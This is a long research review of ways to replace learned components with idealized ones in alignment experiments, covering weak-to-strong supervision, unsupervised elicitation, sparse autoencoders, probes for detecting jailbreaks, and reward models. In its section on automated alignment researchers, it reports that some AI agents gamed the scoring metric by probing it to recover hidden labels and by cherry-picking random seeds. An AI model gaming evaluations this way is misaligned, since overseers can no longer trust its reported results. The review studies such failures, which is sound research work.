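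Correct labels on the same source data would have recovered 1.15 of the 6.37 points lost with plain weak labels, or 18%. When Le and colleagues tested students on the dataset they had learned from, the average gap was 1.01 points. So weak labels account for about one point in either case, and the move to a new dataset accounts for another five. Labelling the same conversations more carefully would recover about one point. Collecting some examples from the target domain, or looking for training that transfers better, would help more.

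This conclusion holds on average but not for every pair. When the Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 is tested on a third dataset, UltraFeedback, weak supervision accounts for 4.81 points of the gap and gold transfer for 3.81. On a few pairs, the student beat the model trained on correct labels, so the weak-supervision gap is negative. A later section covers these cases.

There are also reasons not to read the two parts as pure measures of transfer and label quality. Plain training and ANCHOR use the same weak labels, yet their weak-supervision gaps are 1.15 and 0.23, so the difference must come from the training method. The gold-transfer gap is the same for all four methods because Le and colleagues use one reference model per source dataset. They did not test ANCHOR with correct labels. If that transferred better than ordinary training with correct labels, part of the 5.22 points would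 come from a fault in the training and not be an unavoidable effect of changing datasets.

Some of the 5.22 points may come from differences between the datasets. Several human annotators graded the replies in HelpSteer3, while GPT-4's ratings determined the preferences in UltraFeedback. HelpSteer3's prompts are on average more than three times as long as Anthropic Helpful's. If two datasets reflect different preferences about chatbot replies, a model that perfectly predicted one set of preferences would still make errors on the other. Le and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of prompts, reply styles and labelling policies.

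A change in the data can also come earlier, when the supervisor is labelling, and make the labels worse. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, trained a weak image classifier on ordinary photographs and had it label photographs with 19 kinds of corruption. The student learned from those labels and was tested on images with the same kind of corruption. For 11 of the 19 kinds, it ended up worse than its supervisor. Correct labels for the corrupted images would have removed this problem, because only the supervisor was working on images unlike its training data. Jeon and colleagues got better results by training several weak models and learning how much weight to give each one's labels, which also suggests that the labels were the problem. Replacing the weak labels with correct ones therefore helps a lot when the supervisor has to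 label unfamiliar data, but only a little when the unfamiliar data appear only at test time.

### Golden supervision and labels without a supervisor

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, left out the weak supervisor altogether. Their algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), produces labels from the pretrained model alone and then fine-tunes the model on them. It searches for a set of labels, D, with a high score on

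U(D) = α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions)

Mutual predictability is the sum of the log-probabilities that the model gives each label after seeing all the others. It is high when the labels follow one consistent idea that the model has already learned, such as mathematical correctness. The contradictions term rules out trivial solutions, such as marking everything true, because two different answers to the same problem cannot both be right. The weight α balances the two terms. The search starts from about eight random labels, then adds or revises one label at a time.

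The ceiling in these experiments is "golden supervision", in which the same model learns from the benchmark's correct labels. The accuracies were:

| Task | ICM | Comparison | Labels in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school maths problems (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 78.1% | Correct |
| Spotting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% | Correct |
| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% | Correct |
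| Choosing the better chatbot reply (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.5% | One human judgment each |

On the first three tasks ICM is within about a point of the ceiling, so better labels could add almost nothing. The Alpaca comparison doesn't give a ceiling, because its training labels are individual human judgments while a majority vote of four people decides the test answers. Correct labels can be available even when people are poor judges. On the blog-post task, the five annotators whom the researchers recruited identified the blogger's gender correctly about 60% of the time, but the bloggers had stated their own gender.

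When a result is this close to the ceiling, the correct labels may have leaked into the method. Wen and colleagues suspected this too, writing that the findings seemed too good to be true. To check, they copied the data into a new file without the labels and reran the algorithm, and a co-author replicated the result with separate code and a different model.

Another possible explanation is that the benchmarks are insensitive to labelling errors, so any roughly correct labels would match the ceiling. To test this, Wen and colleagues took correct labels and flipped some at random until they were exactly as accurate as ICM's. The models did worse with these labels on every benchmark. ICM's errors seem to do less harm than random ones, perhaps because they fit patterns the model has already learned. Burns and colleagues argue that weak supervisors' systematic errors, by contrast, are harder to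 overcome than random ones. A team that flips labels at random to estimate the labelling quality it needs could therefore overestimate or underestimate it, depending on the kind of errors its real labellers make.

Wen and colleagues also designed a task that ICM could not solve. They generated pairs of poems, exactly one of which mentioned the word "sun", and declared that poem the better one. The instructions said only to judge which poem was better. The correct answers are a constructed truth, known because the researchers made up the rule. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, ICM did no better than guessing, as expected. Nothing in the model's pretraining links good poems to the sun, so no improvement to the search would help. The failure on this task clearly comes from unsupervised labelling itself, not from its implementation.

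The poem task also shows a limit of the ceiling. A model trained on correctly labelled pairs could learn the rule about the sun from the labels, and its score would then no longer measure only what it had learned in pretraining. On most real tasks, correct labels probably both elicit what the model already knows and teach it something new. A student may therefore fall short of the ceiling because its training never conveyed what the developers wanted, even if that training elicited everything the student knew.

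Real tasks are seldom as arbitrary as the poems, but they often contain a pattern that is more prominent to the model than the truth. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built datasets with this property. In one, a model chooses between a correct and an incorrect solution to a maths problem, and the prompt says that a character agrees with one of the two, picked at random. In another, each political statement is either accurate or inaccurate and leans left or right. When the task was to judge accuracy, most methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead.

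Canavan and colleagues also varied the mix of training examples, since almost all the code a team screens for malice in practice is harmless, and added questions with no right answer. They compared each method with ceilings that used correct labels. No method that used either no labels or only labels for easier tasks was reliable on any of the three challenges. Matching golden supervision on GSM8K is therefore good evidence that the method can draw out a concept when it is the most prominent one in the data, but much weaker evidence about tasks where people could not notice that the model had learned a different concept.

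### Errors that more data cannot remove

A common compromise is to refine weak labels instead of discarding them. The strong model receives some of the weak supervisor's examples and generates new labels, and the student learns from those. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under its assumptions, refinement generally cannot reach the ceiling even with unlimited data.

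They treat the strong model as a mixture of hidden concepts, which can be thought of as personas. For a question x, the model picks a persona k with some probability and then answers as that persona would. Aligning the model changes how often it picks each persona but leaves each persona's answers the same. The ideal labels and the refined labels then differ in only one factor:

ideal: q(y | x) = Σₖ p(y | x, k) × q(k | x)

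refined: q̂(y | x) = Σₖ p(y | x, k) × q̂(k | x)

Here q(k | x) is how often the aligned model should pick persona k, and q̂(k | x) is how often the strong model picks it after seeing the weak examples. Suppose the model should always answer as a careful expert, but after seeing the weak examples it does so only 90% of the time. One refined label in ten will come from the wrong persona, however many the team collects. Training directly on the weak labels leaves a different error that more data can't remove, because the student also learns the weak model's mistakes.

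Somerstep and colleagues compare both with an oracle procedure. It uses the strong model's own outputs to estimate what each persona's answers look like, and the weak model's labels to estimate how often each persona should appear. It then matches the personas across the two estimates and combines the strong model's answers with the weak model's proportions. Its error shrinks towards zero as the data grow. The idealized part here is the training procedure rather than the labels, since the procedure uses no correct labels for the target task. It assumes that the researchers know the mathematical form of the mixture and can fit it, and Somerstep and colleagues say that it may be impractical for real tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

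They also tried a rough version of the oracle with GPT-4o mini as the strong model, which had to learn a particular persona from several smaller models. Training on the weak labels made its answers less accurate. Refinement preserved accuracy but did not fully transfer the persona. The rough oracle, which grouped the strong model's answers into clusters and trained on the cluster closest to the weak labels, preserved accuracy and fully transferred the persona.

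The proof shows that refinement can fall short of the ceiling even when implemented carefully, but it assumes that alignment only changes the proportions of fixed personas. Somerstep and colleagues cite other theoretical models that make different assumptions, and in those models weak labels alone are enough. The proof also does not establish how large the remaining error is in practice. It can be small, since Uzunoğlu and colleagues almost reached the ceiling with filtered labels.

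### The automated researchers and the missing swap

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 that worked on the problem by proposing their own ideas, running experiments and sharing results on a forum. The supervisor was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, the student was a Qwen model with four billion, and the task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer.

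Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best PGR on test data was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, with 800 hours of combined work and at a cost of about $18,000. Taken at face value, a PGR of 0.97 means that training on weak labels worked almost as well as training on correct ones.

The correct labels were used both to set the performance ceiling and to score submissions, and the agents found ways to exploit them. Wen and colleagues write in their technical report that they removed all labels from the agents' workspaces and returned only a PGR for each submission. Some agents still learned correct answers by changing a single prediction and checking whether the PGR rose. Others tried many random seeds and kept the best. Burns and colleagues had faced a milder version of this problem, since they checked their methods against ground truth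 many times, and had set aside GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks until the end. Anthropic says that it detected and disqualified the cheating entries, and the results on new datasets are a fairer test. There, the agents' best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still about double the human baseline on that task. Their second-best had 0.75 on mathematics and made performance worse on coding.

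The researchers then tried one of the agents' best methods, which had a PGR of 0.78 on the small models, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The method corrects weak labels. Before any fine-tuning, the researchers prompt the strong model to choose between two replies and measure the margin, which is how strongly it favours one of them. A statistical model then uses the margins and the supervisor's confidence to estimate how likely each weak label is to be wrong, and the student learns from the corrected labels.

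On a dataset of preferences for helpful replies, the best version of this method improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues report that the margins were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect they failed to elicit the model's preferences properly, because they had only tried making it choose "A" or "B" in a single token, and had not tried letting it reason before choosing or comparing the probabilities it assigned to each full reply.

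Some outside work supports this suspicion. In a 2025 study of unsupervised elicitation, Wen, Ankner and colleagues used a version of ICM to label 5,000 pairs of replies with the pretrained Claude 4 Sonnet. They trained a reward model on those labels and a chatbot on the reward model. On average, the chatbot matched one trained with production-grade human labels, though it was better at chat and safety and worse at maths and coding. The pretrained model can evidently produce usable preferences when asked in a better way. But the data and the reward model used for scoring were different from those in the later trial, so this doesn't show what went wrong there.

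Wen and colleagues report no swap that would settle the question. A useful start would be to train Sonnet 4 on the best available labels for the same pairs of replies, with the same production system, to estimate the largest possible gain. The method's half-point gain is hard to interpret without that estimate. It would be half of the possible gain if correct labels added only one point, in which case the dataset left little room for improvement, but only a twentieth if they added ten.

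If there is a real gap, the next step is to replace the margins with those from a copy of Sonnet 4 that the team has fine-tuned on correct labels for a separate set of pairs. These margins would be close to the best that the model can produce. The team would feed them into the method and leave the weak labels, the statistical model and the student's training unchanged. This oracle would be better than the true preference for each pair, which would make the corrected labels identical to the correct labels, so the experiment would just reproduce the ceiling.

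A large gain would mean that the label-correction idea works at production scale and that elicitation was the problem, so the remaining ways of asking would be worth trying. If the gain were still within the noise while the ceiling was well above it, better elicitation would be unlikely to rescue the method. The problem would be how the method corrects labels, or some feature of the small models and their data that Sonnet 4 does not share. Trying only the richer ways of asking would take less work, and would be just as good if it succeeded. But if it failed, the team still wouldn't know whether the idea was wrong or they hadn't found the right question.

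## Ideal features in place of learned ones

The invented dishonesty detector needed good features as well as good labels. The usual tool for finding features in a real language model is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). When a model processes text, each layer turns every word or word fragment into an activation, a list of numbers (2,304 of them in Google's Gemma-2-2B). Any one number tends to respond to many unrelated things, so the raw list is hard to interpret. Researchers who use SAEs hope that each activation is a sum of a few meaningful directions from a much larger set. A direction is a fixed pattern across the whole list, and one might stand for French text and another for legal language. If activations do work this way, people can read one by checking which directions it contains, and change the model's behaviour by adding or removing some of them.

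An SAE is a small network that researchers train to find such directions without labels. It handles an activation a in two steps:

encoder: f = ReLU(W(a − b) + c)

decoder: â = f₁u₁ + f₂u₂ + … + fₘuₘ + b

The encoder multiplies the activation by learned weights W and sets negative results to zero, which is what ReLU does. This gives a strength f for each feature. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up learned directions u in proportion to their strengths. The whole set of directions is the dictionary, and it often has 32 times as many entries as the activation has numbers. Training adjusts the weights and directions to minimise

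‖a − â‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The squared term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the other penalises using many features. Neither term measures whether a feature is meaningful. Researchers hope that the directions that reconstruct activations accurately and sparsely will also be the meaningful ones.

When a detector or an edit built on an SAE works badly, the fault could lie in any of four places:

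- **The hypothesis.** The model may not store the concept as part of a sparse sum of directions.
- **The dictionary.** The model may store it that way, but the SAE learned the wrong directions.
- **The encoder.** The directions may be right, but the encoder gives them the wrong strengths.
- **The downstream use.** The task may gain nothing from sparse features, even correct ones.

A bad dictionary or encoder is an implementation failure. If the hypothesis is false or the task doesn't benefit, a better SAE won't help.

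### Features computed from labels

Testing the hypothesis separately requires a dictionary that doesn't come from an SAE. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, built one for a single task in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary". Earlier research had found that some attention heads, the components that move information between words, detect which name appears twice and where. Others then copy the remaining name to the output.

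Three attributes describe every prompt of this kind: the name that is the answer, the name that repeats, and which of the two comes first. Makelov and colleagues computed one feature for each value of each attribute by averaging:

feature for "the answer is Mary" = (average activation over prompts where the answer is Mary) − (average activation over all prompts)

They then approximated each activation as the overall average plus one feature for each of the three attributes. To change the answer from Mary to Anna inside the model, they subtracted the Mary feature and added the Anna feature. Simple averages work here because the three attributes vary independently across the prompts. When attributes don't vary independently, they recommend fitting the features by regression. The resulting dictionary is an oracle because it is built using labels for every prompt, and an SAE is trained without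 those labels.

They put this dictionary and the SAEs through three tests:

1. **Reconstruction.** Replace the activations with their reconstructions and measure how strongly the model still prefers the right name. Then remove only the reconstructed part, and check that this does as much damage as replacing the activations with their average.
2. **Control.** Change one attribute by altering a few features. Compare the model's next word with the word it produces when the researchers paste in the activation from a prompt that really does differ in that attribute.
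3. **Interpretation.** Check whether each feature is active on a set of prompts that a person could describe, and whether the features that pass this check affect the model's output.

The ideal dictionary reconstructed each activation well with only three features. In the control test, swapping one feature for another gave the same next word as the real substitution more than 80% of the time. This test has little power for the repeated name, because the model's next word often matched without any edit. The ideal features pass the basic interpretation test by definition.

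Makelov and colleagues then trained SAEs on the same parts of the model, some on prompts from the task and some on general web text. The task SAEs reconstructed the activations noticeably but not disastrously worse than the ideal dictionary. Altering up to six of their features could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the answer. The SAEs trained on general text often needed changes to 32 or more features before the effect was statistically significant, and those edits sometimes removed nearly the whole reconstruction.

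As a lower baseline, the researchers also trained SAEs on the task prompts with the dictionary frozen at its random starting values, so that training could only adjust when to use each random direction. These did much worse than the ordinary task SAEs and about as well as the SAEs trained on general text. The comparison slightly favours the baseline, because its encoder was trained on the task prompts. Even so, the general-text SAEs contained many features that closely matched particular names, and those features gave no more control over the model than random directions did.

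The ideal dictionary's success is good evidence for the sparse-sum hypothesis on this task. The directions exist, there are few of them in each activation, and changing them changes the answer in the expected way. The SAEs' weaker results therefore come from how they were built and trained. The researchers did not tune their SAEs exhaustively, so part of the gap may be easy to close. Results from one task in one small model are also weak evidence about concepts such as deception. Features chosen by people may also be the wrong ideal, since the model may divide up the task differently.

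Two further findings suggest that the training objective is partly responsible for the failure. At one attention head, the activations contained both the answer and the repeated name, and removing either had about the same effect on the model. Across a wide range of settings, the SAEs found features for many answer names but few repeated names. The ideal features for answers were slightly larger than those for repeated names, so Makelov and colleagues subtracted a fraction of the answer features from the activations and retrained the SAEs. The more they subtracted, the more repeated names the SAEs found, because the larger features had kept the SAEs from finding the smaller ones.

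The other finding is that the SAEs often spread the order of the names, which has only two values, over ten or more features, each active on a seemingly arbitrary subset of prompts. In a simplified mathematical model, the researchers showed that an SAE with enough features and suitable random weights can reach a lower training loss than the ideal two-feature SAE. This holds for any strength of sparsity penalty, even with unlimited data. Longer training won't fix an SAE with this problem, because the ideal solution has a higher loss.

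Makelov and colleagues relied on earlier work that had located the relevant parts of GPT-2 Small. Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) automated that step in *SAGE*. They take pairs of prompts that differ in one attribute, use gradients to estimate how much each connection in the model contributes to the change in its answer, and compute ideal features where the estimated effect is largest. They also let each feature's strength vary from prompt to prompt, since not every concept is simply present or absent. They used this procedure to evaluate SAEs on new tasks in Pythia-70M, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B, and report that the ideal features were good enough to serve as a standard. The evidence for the hypothesis still covers only tasks whose attributes a researcher can list in advance.

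### Replacing only the encoder

The ideal features replaced the dictionary and the encoder together. Makelov and colleagues knew which names were in the prompt, so they didn't need an encoder to infer from the activation which features were present. To test the encoder alone, researchers keep the SAE's learned dictionary and search directly for the feature strengths that minimise the training loss on each activation. This method, called inference-time optimisation, takes many steps per activation, while the encoder takes one. Unlike most oracles, it uses extra computation rather than hidden information, so a team that can accept the slower speed could use it in practice.

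There is a theoretical reason to expect a gain. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that a standard SAE encoder can't always find the right feature strengths, even when the activation contains enough information to determine them. Suppose three features share a two-number activation and at most two are active at once. The possible combinations of strengths lie on three planes in three-dimensional space. The encoder's scores, before it sets any to zero, all lie on a single plane, and setting the negative ones to zero can't produce every correct combination. The shortfall is called the amortisation gap, because the encoder applies one general solution to all inputs instead of solving each separately.

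O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on synthetic data with 16 known features, three active at a time, in eight-dimensional activations. They scored each method by the mean correlation coefficient, which matches each learned feature to a true one and averages the correlations, with 1 as a perfect score. When they supplied the true dictionary, direct optimisation scored highest. A larger encoder with a hidden layer also beat the standard one by nearly 10%. When each method had to learn its own dictionary, adding direct optimisation to a trained SAE made little difference. Their simple optimiser may have understated the gain.

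Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, ran the same swap on a larger scale, with between 50 and 10,000 known features. They also tested each method on combinations of features that had not appeared together in training. Direct optimisation with the true dictionary predicted a property of these combinations with about 97% accuracy at every size. (The paper gives this method's lowest correlation with the true features as 0.95 in one place and 0.83 in another.) Direct optimisation with the SAE's dictionary did not meaningfully improve on the SAE, even when it started from the encoder's output. The learned directions were substantially wrong, and no choice of feature strengths could make up for that.

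Together, the two studies fill in a table like the one for the dishonesty detector, though on different synthetic data:

| | SAE-style encoder | Direct optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Learned dictionary | Poor recovery of the true features | About as poor |
| True dictionary | Clearly short of the best score | Near-perfect |

The two parts interact strongly. A better encoder is worth having only with a good dictionary, so the encoder swap alone shows little gain.

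Replacing the encoder after training also misses some of the damage a poor encoder can do. The strengths that the encoder assigns during training determine how each direction in the dictionary changes, so a poor encoder can produce a poor dictionary, which a later swap doesn't repair. In O'Neill and colleagues' experiment, direct optimisation throughout training recovered the features over 10% better than the SAE did, whereas adding it at the end barely helped. On activations from GPT-2 Small, training with the larger encoder also produced features that were easier to describe, with a median score of 0.83 on an automated interpretability test, against about 0.6 for the standard SAE.

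*Beyond SAEs* (2026) follows this reasoning by dropping the learned encoder and optimising the strengths for each activation while the dictionary is still being learned. This isn't a complete remedy, as Barin-Pacela and colleagues found when they tested an older method that also optimises throughout training. With 100 features and enough data, the older method's correlation with the truth rose from about 0.5 to 0.98, while the SAEs did not improve with more data. With 10,000 features, the older method's correlation fell to around 0.3. The true dictionary still worked at that size, so the information was there, but neither method could find the directions.

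Nobody has the true dictionary for a real model, and direct optimisation may also fall short of the ideal. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that several different sets of strengths can fit the same activation equally well, even with the dictionary fixed. Synthetic experiments avoid this problem when the true directions are distinct enough and few are active at once. With a learned dictionary that has many near-duplicate directions, a unique set of strengths isn't guaranteed.

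### Planted features and random directions

With synthetic data, the experimenters choose the true features and mix them into artificial activations. The sparse-sum hypothesis is then true by design, so any failure to recover the features must come from the SAE or its training.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, planted 3,200 features in activations of 100 numbers, with about 20 active at a time. They gave four popular kinds of SAE the correct dictionary size and the correct number of active features. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features for each activation, recovered 99.9% of them. The other three recovered almost none (BatchTopK found three of the 3,200), yet they still explained about 67% of the variation in the activations. A researcher who didn't know the true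 features might have taken that for a decent result.

Some real features occur far more often than others, so the researchers also tried a mix of common and rare ones. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variation, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. This bias matters for alignment because the behaviour people most want to detect may be rare in the SAE's training data.

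Korznikov and colleagues then went back to real models and tested SAEs against versions with random parts, much as Makelov and colleagues had done. In one version, they fixed the dictionary at random directions. In another, they fixed the encoder's weights. In a "soft-frozen" version, each direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) The soft-frozen SAEs came close to fully trained ones on the usual measures:

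| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Variation explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing a fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Soft-frozen directions can still learn a lot, though, which makes them a generous floor. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to another direction perpendicular to that point, and a space with thousands of dimensions has many such directions. The fully frozen dictionary is a stricter floor, and it did clearly worse on reconstruction (0.58) and editing (0.57–0.62). However, it matched the trained SAE at 0.70 in one setting on detecting a concept from a single feature. With tens of thousands of random directions, a few will line up with almost any concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues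 present their results as a criticism of the measures rather than a verdict on SAEs, which the scores support.

An ideal SAE can also test the measures used to evaluate SAEs. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, used synthetic activations with 16,384 planted features and trained 35 SAEs, each with room for 4,096. Chanin also built a perfect SAE by hand, using the true directions of the 4,096 most common features and their exact strengths. A good measure should rank this SAE at or near the top. But it scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs on one widely used measure, which tests whether removing selected features removes a bias from a classifier. When the test removed 50 or more features at a time, better SAEs tended to score worse.

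A team using that measure could perfect its SAE and see the score fall. Chanin found that sparse probing, which trains a simple classifier on a few SAE features, tracked the true quality fairly well. But on the easiest tasks, almost every SAE scored above 0.99, even though the average similarity between their dictionaries and the true directions was only 0.56 to 0.79.

### What probes recover from real models

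In a real model with no planted features, a comparison that takes less work can still show whether an SAE has lost information. A linear probe is a classifier that computes a weighted sum of an activation's numbers, with weights learned from labelled examples, and a dense probe uses all the numbers. If a dense probe can detect a concept from the raw activations but a probe on the SAE's output can't, the SAE lost information that was present. The dense probe isn't an oracle in the usual sense, because teams can deploy one, but its score can serve as the ceiling.

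In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind made this comparison on a safety task, detecting when a user wants help with something harmful. They trained probes on the activations of a nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chatbot. Some of the harmful requests included jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. They then tested the probes on different datasets with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. They expected probes on a few SAE features to do well on the new data, since a probe limited to a handful of meaningful concepts should have fewer chances to learn accidental patterns.

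The dense probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on the new data, meaning it had a 99.9% chance of ranking a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. A probe on the single best SAE feature couldn't fit the training examples. A probe on about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the dense probe on the new data. Fine-tuning the SAE on chatbot conversations closed only about half the gap.

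These sparse probes had two handicaps, the SAE's errors and the limit on how many features they could use. To separate them, Smith and colleagues trained a dense probe on the activation as rebuilt by the SAE. This probe has no limit on features, so any drop comes from what the SAE discards:

| Input to the dense probe | Drop on familiar data | Drop on new data |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt by the original SAE | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
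| Rebuilt by the fine-tuned SAE | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

On new data, using the original SAE's reconstruction raises the probe's misranking rate from about one pair in a thousand to about one in twenty. The increase is more than 25 times smaller on familiar data, so a team that tested only on familiar data would have missed it.

A single task might be a poor fit for SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested them on 113 classification datasets. For each dataset, they used validation data to pick the best of several ordinary probing methods, then picked again with SAE probes among the options, to measure what SAEs would add for someone who already has good alternatives. With plenty of data, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. SAE probes gave no average improvement when data were scarce or the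 classes were unbalanced. In separate head-to-head comparisons, they also lost to ordinary probes when some labels were wrong, and often did worse on eight datasets where the test examples differed from the training ones.

These results show that current SAEs lose useful information, but they don't show that better SAEs would outperform other methods. Smith and colleagues list several possible explanations. The SAEs may have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some, which would be an implementation failure. Or "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case a sparse probe would struggle even with a perfect SAE. An oracle ablation could distinguish between these explanations by training a sparse probe on ideal features, but nobody has such features for harmful intent.

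In a public exchange about the results, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks took the second possibility further. He argued that even if an SAE split activations perfectly into understandable features, sparse probes might not generalise much better than dense ones. On this view, the experiment tested a claim about the downstream use, that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, and not a claim about SAEs. A member of the DeepMind team replied that the size of the gap was still a bad sign, because a good set of concepts should at least come close to the dense probe on a task people care about.

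Barin-Pacela and colleagues found some evidence that the dictionary is at fault here too. With a dictionary learned by direct optimisation on Gemma-2-2B, probes averaged 95.8% accuracy across eight datasets, against 94.6% for a TopK SAE and 95.6% for raw activations. The better dictionary recovered what the SAE had lost, but it beat raw activations by only 0.2 points, and the test used familiar kinds of data. The researchers' theory also predicts that linear probes should fail on new combinations of concepts, because a model represents more concepts than a linear method can separate. They estimate that recovering a million concepts with 100 active at once would take about 20,000 dimensions with a linear method and about 920 with a nonlinear one. The DeepMind probe nevertheless scored 0.999 on new jailbreaks, but it had to detect only one concept and had labelled examples of it.

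A dense probe can't be trained to detect a concept that nobody has thought to label. The DeepMind team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority after seeing its results, but it kept SAEs for exploration. The team had already used them to find a flaw in its own data. One of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless examples contained questions. The team removed this and similar accidental differences before training the final probes, which also helped the dense probe. Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods can catch such problems too, so this use of SAEs is real but perhaps not unique.

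Marks thinks most of the value of interpretability lies in cases where people know which concept they want to control but have no data that isolates it. In one experiment, a classifier that predicted people's professions from short biographies had learned to rely on gender. Marks and colleagues used SAE features to remove that reliance without any examples that separated gender from profession. Deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too. Marks accepts that this made the experiment less impressive, but he still thinks the approach could work where no such shortcut exists.

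For these uses, the probing results and the gap between SAEs and features computed from labels are weak evidence for or against SAEs. An SAE that found an important concept missing from the researchers' list would get no credit for it in a comparison with the ideal dictionary. A fairer test is whether people with the SAE find things in a model that people without it miss, which is how researchers evaluate SAEs as auditing tools.

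## The true reward in place of a learned reward

Reinforcement learning needs a score for everything the system does. A video game supplies one, but no program can reliably score how helpful a chatbot's reply is, and people can't rate every attempt because training may take thousands of hours of experience. Developers therefore train a reward model on a small number of human judgments and use it to score the rest. If the finished system behaves badly, the reward model may be the cause. To find out, researchers can take a task that already has a correct reward, run the method without access to that reward, and then measure how much better the system does when the correct reward replaces the reward model.

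### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied the method to simulated robots and Atari games. Three processes run side by side:

1. The policy, which is the part that chooses actions, practises the task and learns to get high scores from the reward model.
2. People watch pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and choose the better clip.
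3. The reward model trains on all the choices collected so far.

To learn from choices, the reward model has to predict them. It gives each moment of a clip a reward and adds these up to a total, R. It then predicts

P(a person prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If the totals are 3 and 2, the predicted chance is 73%. Training adjusts the rewards until the predictions fit the choices, much as chess ratings are adjusted to fit game results. With chatbots, people compare written replies instead of clips.

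The true reward can train the policy directly, which removes both the human choices and the reward model. Alternatively, a program can answer each comparison by picking the clip with the higher true reward, which idealizes only the human choices. Christiano and colleagues ran both versions. The difference in performance between real people and the program shows how much is lost to human error, and the difference between the program and direct training shows how much is lost by learning the reward from a limited number of comparisons.

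### When the learned reward did better

On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough for the policy to nearly match one trained on the true reward. With 1,400 comparisons answered by the program, the policy did slightly better than the one trained on the true reward. The program's answers were based entirely on the true reward, so the learned reward can't have contained a better goal. Christiano and colleagues suggest that it was easier to learn from because the reward model assigned positive reward to any behaviour that usually led to a high reward later, an effect known as reward shaping.

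On a task with a four-legged robot called Ant, human choices worked clearly better than the program's, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. The true reward already included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful. On the other robot tasks, a human choice was between half as useful as one of the program's and equally useful.

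The Atari games were harder. With the program answering the comparisons, the results against direct training on the true reward were:

| Game | Result with the learned reward |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | Equal or close, with 3,300 comparisons |
| Seaquest, Qbert | Nearly equal in the end, but slower |
| Space Invaders, Breakout | Never equal, though the policy improved a lot |
| Enduro | Poor, as with the true reward |

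In the driving game Enduro, a policy that acts at random seldom passes another car, so it seldom earns a reward. People tended to reward any progress towards passing, and the policy trained on their choices beat the one trained on the true reward. On Qbert, the policy trained on human choices never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Each result with human choices comes from a single run, while the others are averages of three or five runs, so the size of the advantage from human choices on Ant and Enduro is uncertain.

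The true reward defines the goal of these tasks, but it isn't always the best signal to train on. The score of a policy trained on it is therefore a useful ceiling, but other policies can sometimes exceed it. A later section covers other ways to exceed a ceiling. More exact information did not always help the reward model either. In one variant, the program reported each clip's exact total reward instead of choosing between two clips. This worked much worse on the robot tasks, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that the model struggled to predict them.

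Perfect answers also don't guarantee a good reward model. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the programmed comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward, because the policy later did things that the early clips didn't include. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to win any, which led to endless rallies.

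Researchers still use this design, but some recent versions give the learned reward an unfair advantage. In *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026), each algorithm first attempts a task with the true reward or preference. The researchers save 500 recordings of its behaviour, draw 100,000 comparisons from them, train three reward or preference models on these, and run the algorithm again with the learned models. Because the recordings come from a system that had the true reward, they probably include good behaviour that a real team could not record. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) points out the same advantage in two methods it uses for comparison. Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by taking their clips from the policy being trained on the learned reward.

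### What a random reward achieves

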